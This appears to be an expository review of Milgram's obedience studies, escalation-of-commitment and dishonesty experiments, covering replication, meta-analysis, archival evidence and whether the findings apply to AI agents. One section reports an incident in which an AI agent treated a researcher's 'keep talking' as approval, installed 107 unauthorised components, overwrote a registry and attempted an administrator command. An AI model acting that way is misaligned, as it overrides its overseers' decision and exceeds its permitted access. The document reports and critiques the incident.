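# Classic Findings on Incremental Wrongdoing: Replication, Disputed Interpretations and Their Use as Evidence about AI Agents

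## The human findings and the claims drawn from them

Incremental wrongdoing is serious wrongdoing that a person reaches through a series of acts, each only slightly worse than the last. Most of the experimental evidence cited for it comes from three lines of research. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran obedience experiments at Yale University in which ordinary adults gave what looked like dangerous electric shocks to a stranger. In 1976 Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organisations, described escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action, especially one they chose themselves. More recent experiments study slippery-slope dishonesty, in which a person's dishonest acts become larger or more frequent with repetition. Researchers have also written historical case studies, such as Diane Vaughan's account of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster,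 which *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) summarises as the gradual redefinition of an unsafe practice as normal, but no experiment can replicate a single launch decision.

Some researchers now cite the same findings to explain or predict how AI agents behave. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a sequence of actions, with a record of its earlier actions as input. Whether the findings support these claims depends on what the human experiments measured, which short summaries tend to leave out.

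### The basic procedures

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area for a supposed study of memory and learning. Each met a 47-year-old accountant who had been trained to pose as another volunteer. A rigged draw made the real participant the teacher and the accountant the learner, while a third man, the experimenter, gave the instructions. The learner sat in the next room, strapped to a chair with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher tested him on word pairs and was told to punish each wrong answer with a shock from a generator with 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. With each error, the teacher had to move up one switch and call out the voltage. The learner received no shocks, but the teacher got a real 45-volt shock as a sample.

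The learner made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent, and the experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended. The obedience rate, the share of participants who continued to the highest shock, was 65% (26 of 40). Milgram also ran other versions, including one in which the learner protested aloud at 150 volts. Uzelac and Yang, in the textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority*, describe a protest at 150 volts as part of the standard procedure, so two descriptions of the Milgram experiment may refer to different versions.

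Staw's investment task is a business case on paper. The participant plays a financial executive at a company with falling profits and gives $10 million to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Five years later in the story, new figures show either that the chosen division has recovered while the other has kept losing money, or the reverse. The participant then divides another $20 million between the two. Some participants instead read that somebody else made the first choice. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, note that Staw had participants write their names on every page to strengthen their sense of responsibility. Staw reported that people gave a failing division far more when they had picked it themselves.

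Dishonesty experiments let participants gain by lying. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) describes four common designs. In a die-roll task, participants roll in private and report the number for money, such as $1 for a one and $2 for a two. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but a fair die averages 3.5, so a large group that reports an average of 4.2 almost certainly includes liars. Coin-flip tasks work the same way with two outcomes. In matrix tasks, participants search grids for two numbers that add up to exactly 10 and mark their own work. The experimenter then compares the scores they claim with those of a group whose answers were checked. In a sender–receiver game, the lie is a message to another participant, who typically loses what the liar gains.

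### Five claims and the comparison each one needs

Writers draw at least five claims from this research and often run them together.

| Claim | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Many people go all the way | The share who reach the last step, against what informed people expected |
| Small steps take people further than one large request (the gradual-step effect) | People led up by steps, against people asked for the same final act at once |
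| Dishonest acts grow with repetition | A person's later lies, against the same person's earlier lies for the same reward |
| People responsible for a failing choice invest more in it | People who made the failing choice, against people who inherited it |
| Observers overlook misconduct that worsens slowly | Observers of a slow decline, against observers of a sudden drop to the same level |

In Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a detailed description of the procedure had predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would. The experiment cannot show how much the gradual increase in voltage contributed to this obedience, because every participant went through the same small steps. Suppose Milgram had asked another 40 men to press the 450-volt switch at the learner's first mistake. If 26 had done it, the small steps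 would have added nothing, whereas if only two had, the steps would have accounted for nearly all of the obedience. The published result is compatible with both outcomes. Milgram lists thirteen features of the situation that might explain the obedience and the strain it caused, including Yale's reputation and the lack of time for reflection, but he does not list the small size of the steps.

Many readers fill that gap with the foot-in-the-door effect, the greater willingness to grant a large request after granting a small one. Uzelac and Yang mention it as one possible factor in Milgram's results. Experiments on the effect do include the needed comparison group, people who hear only the large request. But the effect concerns two requests, while Milgram's teachers faced thirty, and it is unclear whether it extends to giving painful shocks to a protesting victim.

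Milgram's script fixed the size of every voltage increase, so a teacher's progress to higher shocks cannot show that his own willingness to do harm was growing. Neil Garrett and colleagues let participants choose the size of the lie. Over many trials, participants estimated how much money in pennies a glass jar held, and under some conditions they profited from a wrong figure. According to the summary in *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, dishonesty that benefited the participant grew from trial to trial, although no authority pressed them to go further. This kind of drift could therefore occur without obedience, and a teacher in Milgram's experiment could obey to the last switch without drifting. The ordinary one-shot die roll is no evidence of drift either, because each participant has only one chance to lie.

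Staw's test of escalation of commitment involved no dishonesty and no victim, since splitting a research budget badly is only a mistake. Participants made a single follow-up decision rather than a series of rising steps. A large sum for the failing division is weak evidence of escalation by itself, because an executive might have sound reasons to rescue it. The claim therefore depends on the difference between the sums allocated by people who made the original choice and by people who took it over.

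Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested the claim about observers in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. They showed participants 16 pictures of jars that each held about $10, with an estimate under each picture. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. For half the participants, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round to $14. For the other half, they stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Over the last six rounds, when everyone saw the same inflated estimates, participants approved 52% of them after the slow rise and 24% after the jump.

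This design compares gradual with abrupt change, but participants were judging someone else's worsening conduct, which limits its use as evidence for the gradual-step effect. The separation between judging and doing wrong is not complete, because approvers earned 4% of every estimate they passed, at some risk of a fine, and Gino and Bazerman count approving an inflated figure as unethical in itself. Even so, a person who approves someone else's gradually worsening conduct is in a different position from a person who is led step by step into doing harm.

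### Replication, effect size and publication bias

A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, came close to this with Staw's task. They used a Polish translation of the original text but dropped a step in which responsible participants justified their first choice in writing. They found no escalation among 365 people. The missing step could explain this result, since writing a justification may commit people more strongly to a choice.

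A partial replication repeats only some of the original procedure. Jerry Burger's 2009 obedience study followed Milgram's script up to the learner's protest at 150 volts, then stopped to spare participants the worst of the stress. Any conclusion about 450 volts drawn from such a study is an inference from Milgram's older data.

Researchers preregister a study by publicly recording its hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data. Without this, readers can't easily tell whether the researchers made defensible analysis choices because of the results they gave. Białek and colleagues, for instance, excluded 60 of their 425 participants for answering too fast or too slowly. Preregistering such a cut-off assures readers that nobody chose it after seeing how it affected the results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports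 a preregistered replication of Staw that partially supported the original finding. In a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the results.

Replications also need a common measure of how large an effect is. Statistical significance will not do, because a trivial difference becomes significant in a big enough sample. The usual measure for two groups is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

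d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ pooled standard deviation

In Gino and Bazerman's experiment, participants who saw the slow rise approved an average of 3.11 of the last six estimates (SD 2.18), and those who saw the jump approved 1.45 (SD 1.64). The groups were the same size, so the pooled standard deviation is 1.93. Dividing the difference of 1.66 by 1.93 gives an effect size (d) of 0.86, which is large by the usual convention (0.8 or more). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the slow-rise group would have approved more estimates than about 80% of the people in the other group.

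Those figures illustrate the arithmetic, but there is reason for caution in using them for anything more. Gino has since faced allegations of data fraud over other papers, and denies them. Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work, has a page on this article.

How much a failed replication shows also depends on the size of effect it could have detected. A small study can easily miss a real effect. Białek and colleagues calculated that their sample had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.26, so their null result counts against a medium or large effect of responsibility but does not rule out a very small one.

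A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies of one question, typically by averaging their effects and giving more weight to the more precise studies. It can also reveal patterns that no single study could. Gerlach and colleagues pooled 565 experiments with 44,050 choices and found that similar shares of people lie in die-roll and matrix tasks, but that liars in die-roll tasks lie by much more. An overall average can therefore hide differences between the studies it combines.

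A meta-analysis also depends on which studies are available. Publication bias arises because significant results are more likely to be published than null results. If 20 laboratories test an effect that does not exist, about one will get a significant result by chance at the usual 5% threshold. If only that laboratory publishes, averaging the published results cannot correct for the 19 missing ones. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of such bias in almost all their measures of dishonesty.

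For *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) collected 286 test results from 99 of the articles in that meta-analysis, and 193 of the results were significant at the 5% level. Bartoš estimated from the pattern of results that only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run, published or not, were significant, and that exact repeats of the significant ones would succeed about 38% of the time. Both estimates are uncertain (5% to 19% and 26% to 49%), and one person did all the coding. However, Bartoš reached much the same conclusion after replacing a quarter of the results with simulated ones from well-run studies.

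### A human finding in a paper about an AI agent

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reports an incident in a University of Cincinnati laboratory. An AI agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended installing a software tool, and a second agent passed on the lead researcher's decision against it. Six hours later the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and said "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent treated this as approval. In about twelve minutes it installed 107 unauthorised components, overwrote a registry and attempted a command reserved for administrators. When it met an obstacle, it turned to more powerful operations. Cuadros and Maiga write that the pattern "parallels escalation of commitment", citing Staw's 1976 paper, and conclude that each increase in privilege should require separate authorisation.

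They acknowledge the limits of a single incident in a permissive system, and their recommendation is sensible regardless of Staw's results. The parallel with Staw's experiment has weaker support. His claim depends on comparing people who made the failing choice with people who inherited it, but nobody gave the half-finished installation to a fresh agent to see whether it would have stopped. The agent also ran into technical barriers, whereas Staw's participants received evidence that their choice had been a poor one. Barkett and colleagues did run the comparison, by giving Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI language model. Deciding alone, the model put an average of $4.65 million into a failing division it had chosen itself and $5.18 million into one it had inherited, a difference in the opposite direction to Staw's result (d = −0.54).

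## What Milgram's records show participants did

The 65% obedience rate that most summaries quote comes from the first of 23 conditions that Milgram ran between August 1961 and May 1962, with 780 participants in all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the results and checked the counts against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. They left out two conditions in which continuing to 450 volts meant defying the experimenter; all 40 participants in those conditions stopped. In the other 21 conditions, 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) continued to 450 volts, ranging from almost none of the participants in some conditions to almost all in others.

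| What set the condition apart | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Somebody else pressed the switches while the participant read the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| The learner pounded on the wall but never spoke (the 1963 paper) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| The participant held the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
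| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

In some conditions, actors played fellow teachers. In eight of the 21 conditions, most participants reached 450 volts, and in one more, exactly half did. Across all conditions, 43.6% did, but this figure is no better than 65% as an estimate of how obedient people generally are, because it depends on which variations Milgram happened to run and how many people he put in each.

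In Milgram's first condition, 26 of 40 participants (65%) went to the end. The same number did so when the learner complained of heart trouble, and again when all the teachers were women. In the version with spoken protests but no extra mention of the heart, the count was 25 of 40, or 62.5%, which some writers quote as the famous result. *Milgram Revisited* (Smeulers, 2020) attributes the 65% to this voice-feedback version, although in Milgram's 1963 paper the learner only pounds on the wall.

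Each condition had only 20 or 40 participants, so chance alone could produce sizeable differences. For a result of 26 out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. Milgram ran the heart-trouble version twice with different actors as learner and experimenter, and obedience was 65% the first time and 50% the second. He also moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where 19 of 40 participants (47.5%) continued to the end. The gap between this and the 62.5% at Yale, which writers usually attribute to the university's prestige, is 15 percentage points, the same as the gap between the two casts of actors.

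### How the synthesis separated the influences

Comparing conditions two at a time wastes most of the data, and many pairs differ in more than one respect. Haslam and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several features changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while the others stay the same. They described every condition by 14 features. Thirteen were simple yes-or-no codes, such as whether the experimenter left the room. The remaining one ranked the learner's closeness from 0 (in another room and making no cries) to 3 (touching the teacher). In outline, the model is:

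ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

Here p is the probability that a participant reaches 450 volts, each x is a feature of the condition, and each b is the weight that best fits the data. A negative weight means the feature is associated with less obedience. For example, the weight for the experimenter giving no instruction to raise the shocks was −2.79, which multiplies the odds of reaching 450 volts by about 0.06. This would reduce a 65% chance (odds of 1.86 to 1) to about 10% (odds of 0.11 to 1).

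Eight of the 14 features had a statistically reliable association with obedience. Participants were less likely to reach 450 volts when the experimenter did not specify the shock level, when two experimenters gave conflicting instructions, when the experimenter was away, and when fellow teachers refused to continue. They were also less likely to do so when the learner was physically closer or was someone they already knew. Obedience was higher when somebody else pressed the switch and, to the researchers' surprise, when the person in charge appeared to be a fellow volunteer instead of a scientist.

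Haslam and colleagues warn that this last result may be unreliable. The raw rates point slightly the other way, with 38% obedience to a peer and 44% to a scientist. The adjusted result depends a good deal on one group of 20, in which 11 people obeyed a peer after the experimenter had put him in charge and left. In two other conditions with an absent experimenter, 24 of 80 continued. Still, the adjustment does correct a common reading of Milgram, that people obey only legitimate authorities. Textbooks often support this reading with a condition in which only 4 of 20 participants followed a peer to 450 volts. In that condition the peer only suggested shock levels and the participant was free to ignore him, so the lack of a clear instruction could explain the low rate.

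The analysis found no reliable effect of the Bridgeport setting, the teacher's sex, the learner's heart trouble or his insistence beforehand on being free to leave. Pressure from fellow teachers to obey narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Features of the experimenter and features of the relation between teacher and learner had about equal predictive power, so an explanation based only on the authority figure or only on the victim leaves out much of the pattern. The whole model had a Nagelkerke R² of 0.30 (0 means no predictive value and 1 a perfect fit), and people in the same situation still behaved very differently from one another.

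The regression is limited because Milgram added conditions as ideas occurred to him and did not design them as one experiment. Seven of the 14 features occur in only one condition each, so the model cannot separate their effects from those of anything else peculiar to that condition. For example, *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram’s obedience experiments in introductory social psychology* (Griggs and Whitehead, 2015) reports that Milgram held the sessions with friends and relatives in Bridgeport too, and that the learners addressed their protests to the teacher instead of the experimenter. Haslam and colleagues coded this condition as a Yale one and did not code whom the learner addressed, so their estimate for friendship may include the effect of a direct appeal from the victim.

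Four conditions had two parts, so their counts also depend on which part is used. For the condition with two disagreeing experimenters, Haslam and colleagues used the second part, in which 4 of 20 participants reached 450 volts. Smeulers writes that everyone stopped in this condition, but she may be describing the first part, which ended at 150 volts. The 14 features do not include the size of the voltage steps, so the synthesis provides no evidence for or against a gradual-step effect.

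### What the Yale archive revealed about procedure

Researchers gained access to Milgram's papers at Yale in the mid-1990s. The notes, letters and audio recordings show how he developed the procedure and how far the sessions departed from the published description.

*Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) describes a long period of adjustment before the first official condition. In a pilot study in July 1961, teachers could neither see nor hear the learner, and nearly all of them went to the end. Milgram thought that a rate near 100% would leave him no scale for comparing conditions, so he had the learner kick the wall at 300 and 315 volts. The first official condition, which began in August, then produced the 65% rate. That rate is a real count of what participants did in a situation Milgram had adjusted so that many people would continue and some would not.

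Milgram also tuned the size of the voltage steps. The Australian writer Gina Perry, a co-author of *Meta-Milgram*, found in his notebooks that he increased the number of switches from 12 to 30 while developing the generator. Russell lists the escalating shocks among Milgram's "binding factors", the features that keep people at a task they would prefer to leave. But Milgram was changing many things at once, so the pilot results do not isolate the effect of the extra switches.

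The experimenter also departed from the script during the sessions. Perry listened to about 140 recordings and found his prompting looser than the fixed sequence of four prods in Milgram's 1963 paper. In the condition with women, he prompted one participant 26 times and others 14, 11 and 9 times. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Brannigan, 2013) recounts another session from Perry's book, in which a woman sat idle for half an hour, the experimenter brought her coffee, and she eventually gave in and continued.

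The script allowed the experimenter to restart the sequence of prods each time a participant balked, so a high number of prompts does not by itself break the published rules. The experimenter did break them if he continued after a participant refused the fourth prod, or if he invented new prods. The psychologist Stephen Gibson found both repeated and out-of-order prods on the tapes, along with five that Milgram never published. Milgram also never mentioned in his publications that, in the voice-feedback condition, the experimenter sometimes left the room, supposedly to check on the learner, and came back to report that the learner was fine and willing to go on. Griggs and Whitehead point out that this probably made the learner's situation seem less serious.

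These departures matter most for comparisons between conditions. Perry found that the experimenter kept closely to the four-prod limit in the early variations but less closely in later ones. Since Milgram ran the conditions mostly one after another, a difference between an early and a late one could partly reflect how hard the experimenter pushed. The same problem affects conditions with equal results. Women obeyed as often as men, 26 of 40 in each case, but this comparison is much less informative if the women faced more pressure.

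Gibson also found that participants overwhelmingly resisted the prods that sounded most like orders. But the experimenter was supposed to say "You have no other choice, you must go on" only to people who had already refused three times. They were the least likely to continue no matter what he said, so their resistance doesn't show that orders backfire.

Milgram also did not publish some of his results. His 1974 book covers 18 conditions. According to Griggs and Whitehead, he never reported the one that put a peer in charge, and he only briefly described two others, including the one with friends and relatives, whose outcome he did not publish. In one session of that condition, a father faced pressure to shock his own son. Milgram wrote in a private note that the outcome was "as powerful a demonstration of disobedience" as could be found. Perry suggests that he withheld it either because it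 undercut his message or because he could not defend asking people to hurt someone close to them. Russell favours the second explanation.

Leaving out those three conditions raised the share of participants who reached 450 volts only slightly, from 43.6% to 44.5% (294 of 660). Milgram also published several other conditions with very low obedience. Because of the omissions, however, readers did not learn how sharply obedience could fall when the participant knew the victim.

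The archive also contradicts the impression Milgram gave about debriefing, the explanation that researchers owe to people they have deceived. A passage in his 1963 paper headed "Interview and dehoax" describes a friendly reconciliation between teacher and learner. Yet roughly 600 participants in the first 18 conditions left without learning that the shocks were fake. The staff apparently told many of them that the generator's labels applied to small animals and that the learner had been in less pain than he seemed. Milgram feared that word would spread through New Haven and spoil the later sessions. Before learning the truth, one man checked the death notices for the learner's name. Most participants learned it from a report that Milgram mailed them in July 1962.

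Late debriefing could not have changed how participants behaved in the laboratory, but it gives readers a reason to check Milgram's other statements about procedure against the records. It also affects how to interpret the answers to his questionnaire about whether participants had believed in the shocks, because he sent it with the report that revealed the deception.

### Replies from Milgram's defenders

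Smeulers cites the sociologist Harry Perlstadt, who argues that Milgram kept within the ethical guidelines of the early 1960s and was one of the first researchers to publish a debriefing procedure. This is a fair point about the standards of the time, but it does not excuse an account that misled readers about what most participants heard. Russell, by contrast, accepts that the experiments were highly unethical, more so than people had realised, but considers them methodologically valid.

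Russell's main argument is that other researchers have typically obtained similarly high obedience rates by following Milgram's published description, without his experimenter or his improvised prods. Smeulers agrees that later studies generally confirmed the findings. Russell also draws on Gibson, who regards perfect standardisation as an ideal that no experiment achieves. Gibson borrows a comparison from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, that a map is useful even though it cannot show every aspect of the terrain.

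Replication is good evidence against the claim that one man's bullying produced the high obedience rates. It is weaker support for the comparisons between conditions, because the pressure on participants may have varied along with the feature under study. For example, repeating the basic procedure elsewhere cannot show whether women and men faced equal pressure at Yale in 1962.

Brannigan thinks Perry's findings should change how scholars see Milgram, but calls her evidence anecdotal because she had recordings for only 140 of the 780 participants and could not survey former participants systematically. A session with 26 prompts proves that heavy pressure occurred, but to measure how much such pressure raised the obedience rate, researchers would have to code it in every available session and compare it with the outcome.

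People who have studied the tapes also disagree about how the experimenter behaved. Perry hears bullying and coercion. David Kaposi, a psychotherapist and lecturer at the Open University, writes in *‘Please continue’* that the experimenter was "clearly not a bully" and that participants quit as soon as they found him rude. Both descriptions could be accurate for different sessions, especially if the experimenter's manner changed over the months.

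### Broken rules on the recordings

Kaposi and David Sumeghy have since studied the tapes more systematically. Their paper, *From Legitimate to Illegitimate Violence* (2026), covers 136 full recordings from the four conditions closest to the standard procedure. They examined whether participants who gave all the shocks also followed their other instructions. The figures below come from two accounts of the paper, Petrova's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (2026) and Robbins's *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*.

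For each shock in the supposed memory test, the teacher had to read out a word with four possible matches, judge the learner's answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and then read out the correct pair. Participants first practised on ten words, seven of which led to a shock. The experimenter corrected their mistakes and told them it was very important to follow the procedure exactly. A printed copy of the instructions lay on the desk throughout.

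Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation whenever a participant failed to carry out one of these steps properly. Violations included omissions, in which the participant left out a step, such as announcing the voltage before pressing the switch, and commissions, in which the participant performed a step in a way that defeated its purpose. The most common violation in the obedient sessions was a commission in which participants read out the next question while the learner was still shouting. The learner could not hear the question, so he was bound to fail and receive another shock.

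None of the participants who reached 450 volts followed the five steps in every shock sequence. On average, they violated at least one step in 48.4% of their sequences. Among participants who eventually refused, the average was 30.6% of the sequences they completed before stopping, and seven of them made no violations. Obedient participants talked over the learner in 28.7% of the sequences in which he protested, compared with 9.4% for the refusers. They also skipped the voltage announcement more often, a step Milgram had included to keep reminding participants how strong the shocks had become.

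Milgram's 1963 paper defines an obedient subject as one who "complies with experimental commands fully" and gives every shock. These results show that nobody in the obedient group met the first half of that definition, if it is taken literally. Milgram's score recorded only the last switch a participant pressed, so a careful teacher and one who shouted questions over the learner's screams could get the same score.

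The gap between 48.4% and 30.6% may partly reflect when participants left, because violations were rare at the beginning and common later, and refusers left before the end. Suppose all participants break a rule in 10% of the first ten sequences and 60% of the remaining twenty. Someone who finishes will average 43%, while someone who behaves identically but stops after 15 shocks will average 27%. Robbins calls the published rates standardised but does not explain the adjustment. The figures on talking over the learner are more persuasive, since Robbins also reports that obedient participants did this more than refusers at every protest. A difference in when people left cannot easily produce that pattern.

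The experimenter rarely stepped in when participants broke the rules of the memory test. Robbins notes that Milgram's script had prods for a teacher who hesitated to give a shock but none for one who forgot to read out the answer. Together with Perry's findings, this suggests that the experimenter worked hard to keep the shocks going but did very little to keep the test meaningful.

Kaposi and Sumeghy argue that this silence allowed a supposedly legitimate study to turn into senseless violence, and that it may have been a form of coercive control over the participants. In *Milgram and Beyond*, which describes a wider project on 210 sessions, Kaposi likewise attributes the experimenter's power to his disengagement rather than to explicit instructions.

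The synthesis of all the conditions makes that hard to fully accept. Obedience collapsed when nobody told participants to raise the voltage, and it was lower when the experimenter was away. His silence about the memory test may have mattered, but only alongside a clear instruction to keep increasing the shocks. Nobody can measure the effect of that silence from the recordings, because he was silent in nearly all cases. Measuring it would require sessions in which he corrected every lapse, for comparison.

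The audio is good evidence of what people said, in what order and how long they waited, but poor evidence of why. A participant who reads aloud while the learner screams might be trying not to hear him, hurrying to finish the session, too anxious to keep track of the procedure's five steps, or convinced the screams are fake. These would all sound much the same on tape, and Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge that they cannot tell stress or forgetfulness from a deliberate way of coping. The tapes also don't record nods or glances between the participant and the experimenter.

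### Rising violations as evidence of incremental wrongdoing

In one respect, the rise in violations is clearly better evidence of a slide into wrongdoing than the rise in voltage. Milgram fixed the voltage steps, but participants decided how carefully to treat the learner between shocks, so any worsening in their conduct came from them.

Even so, the pattern of violations does not fit incremental wrongdoing very well. Violations were infrequent while the learner was quiet and rose steeply once he began to protest. A reaction to the protests would explain this at least as well as a habit that grew by repetition. The count also combines acts of very different moral weight, such as forgetting to announce a voltage, which does the learner no obvious harm, and talking over him, which guarantees another shock. A higher frequency of violations also does not mean that each was a little worse than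 the last. The group average could rise smoothly even if every participant changed abruptly, but at different points.

The violations after about 330 volts are more suggestive. The learner had fallen silent, yet violations continued at a high rate until the last shock, with more than 60% of obedient participants still skipping steps. If the protests alone had caused the lapses, we would expect somewhat fewer of them once the protests stopped. Perhaps participants had become used to doing the job badly. But they also had little reason left to do it well, since reading out the correct answer is pointless when the learner no longer responds and may be unconscious.

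To show that small lapses led to larger ones, researchers would need to find that a participant's early violations predicted his later conduct, after allowing for how stressed or sceptical he was at the start. The published comparison offers little sign of this, because participants who finished and those who refused both committed few early violations. A stronger test would have some participants hear the learner's protests at the first shock and others only after a long series of shocks without protests. If repetition increases rule-breaking, the second group should already be breaking more rules than the first when it starts to hear the protests.

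Robbins extends the finding to AI by comparing the printed instructions on the desk to the early part of a language model's input, which remains available but loses influence as uncorrected lapses accumulate after it. This idea can be tested on AI agents, but the Milgram recordings provide little support for it because they do not establish that, even in people, uncorrected lapses caused the later ones.

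## Whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real

The incredulity hypothesis is the view that Milgram's participants generally did not believe the shocks were real. Milgram counted a participant who went to 450 volts as obedient whether he thought he was torturing somebody or playing along with a staged scene. If most obedient participants thought the scene was staged, they did nothing seriously wrong, and their behaviour is poor evidence about incremental wrongdoing.

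### Signs of safety in the laboratory

Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, made the classic case that participants doubted the shocks were real. They listed details of the procedure that did not fit together. The experimenter said he was studying how punishment affects memory, but he could have done the participant's job himself, and he let the participant deliver shocks with almost no training. Most oddly, he calmly took notes and asked people to go on with a fairly trivial experiment while a man demanded to be let out. Orne and Holland argued that because most people assume scientists are responsible, participants would naturally conclude that nobody was getting hurt.

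They compared the teacher to a volunteer at a magic show who releases a guillotine blade over another volunteer's neck. The magician has already split a cabbage with the blade. The volunteer may laugh nervously, but he pulls the lever because he knows everything will be all right.

Orne had some evidence for this from earlier experiments with Frederick Evans. Five of six deeply hypnotised people obeyed an instruction to throw what appeared to be fuming nitric acid at another person, as did all six people pretending to be hypnotised. Participants also agreed to take a coin out of the acid with their bare fingers and to pick up a snake they knew to be poisonous. Afterwards they said they had never doubted that the researchers had taken precautions. Orne's colleagues, who were not taking part in an experiment, all refused to try any of these tasks. On this account, an experimenter who tells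 someone to do something terrible also unintentionally signals that it must be safe.

The same reasoning gives a different explanation for one of Milgram's best-known findings, that obedience fell as the learner came closer. It fell to 40% when he sat in the same room and lower still when the teacher had to touch him. Milgram thought that closeness made it harder to put the victim out of mind. Orne and Holland thought that good actors were more convincing at close range. Only their explanation requires a larger share of participants to believe the shocks were real as the learner comes nearer, so comparing belief across these conditions would help to separate the two.

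Orne and Holland also argued from the condition in which the learner complained of heart trouble. No learning study could justify risking a man's life, they wrote, so anybody who kept shocking him after he fell silent must have seen through the deception. This argument is circular because it treats obedience as proof of disbelief, when the question is whether people who believed would obey.

Holland's own replication, from 1967, is better evidence. In pilot sessions, participants told him they had been certain that the silent learner had escaped or been released, so he added moans and groans after the strong shocks. Even then, three-quarters of the people in the ordinary condition said under careful questioning that they had not really believed the deception. Holland also tipped off two other groups. He warned one that there would be something "fishy" about the experiment and told them to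 behave like regular participants. He told the other that the shocks were only a tenth of their labelled strength. Neither group's obedience differed significantly from the ordinary group's. An experimenter who didn't know which participants had been tipped off could not identify them from their behaviour, because all three groups seemed anxious and uncomfortable.

Orne and Holland concluded that neither obedience nor visible distress reveals what a participant believes. But Holland had told the warned group to act like everybody else, so they may have faked some of their distress. The other group thought the 450-volt switch delivered a tenth of that, or 45 volts. This was the strength of the sample shock that every teacher received, which Orne and Holland describe as extremely uncomfortable. These participants had good reason to feel bad, since they thought they were giving real shocks to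 a man who wanted to leave.

The figure of three-quarters depends on how Holland asked. Orne had earlier described a "pact of ignorance", in which a participant who sees through a deception keeps quiet so as not to spoil his data, and the experimenter doesn't press him for the same reason. Persistent questioning can get such participants to admit their suspicions, but it can also lead people to report doubts they did not have at the time, especially once the questions make it obvious that there was something to doubt.

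### Milgram's questionnaire

Orne and Holland complained in 1968 that Milgram had published no data on belief. He replied in 1972 with the results of a questionnaire he had mailed to participants. According to Russell, 80.1% said they had "fully" or "probably" believed the shocks were real. This total includes the 24% who had some doubts but thought the learner was probably getting the shocks, so about 56% fully believed. About 20% of participants were unsure or leaned towards disbelief.

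Griggs and Whitehead report Gina Perry's argument that only about half of the participants fully believed the shocks were real, and that two-thirds of those disobeyed. Some of the others told Milgram why they had doubts. One found it hard to believe that Yale would let a volunteer take such punishment, and also thought the labels on the generator were far-fetched and the learner's answers too poor to be genuine. Another had secretly lowered the voltage and noticed that the learner seemed to be in more pain. The cries were tape recordings that grew worse on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the teacher pressed.

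Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata also compared the answers with behaviour in each condition, but Milgram never published the analysis. Perry found it in the archive and reanalysed it with Augustine Brannigan, Richard Wanner and Henderikus Stam in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, published online in 2019. In 18 of 23 conditions, participants who said they had fully believed the learner was in pain gave lower average shocks than those who had not. If belief were unrelated to behaviour, a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 5, in either direction, would occur about 1% of the time. Because the analysis compares people within each condition, it also avoids the problem that a nearby learner might increase both belief and defiance.

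The count of 18 conditions shows the direction of the difference but not its size. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the team had questionnaires from 656 of the 780 participants (about 84%), and that 56% of these respondents had defied the experimenter. Perry told Dolan that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

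### The obedience rate among full believers

These published figures give a rough estimate of how many people continued to 450 volts while fully believing the shocks were real. Of the 656 respondents, 368 (56.1%) fully believed this. If two-thirds of them disobeyed, 245 stopped and 123 continued to 450 volts. In the whole group, 289 people (44%) obeyed, so the other 166 obedient participants had at least some doubt.

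| | Reached 450 volts | Stopped earlier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully believed | 123 | 245 | 368 |
| Everyone else | 166 | 122 | 288 |
| All respondents | 289 | 367 | 656 |

The obedience rate is 33% among full believers (123 of 368), 58% among everyone else (166 of 288) and 44% overall. The first two rates are sensitive to rounding in the "two-thirds" figure for the share of full believers who disobeyed. If the true share was 62%, the obedience rate would be 38% among full believers and 52% among everyone else.

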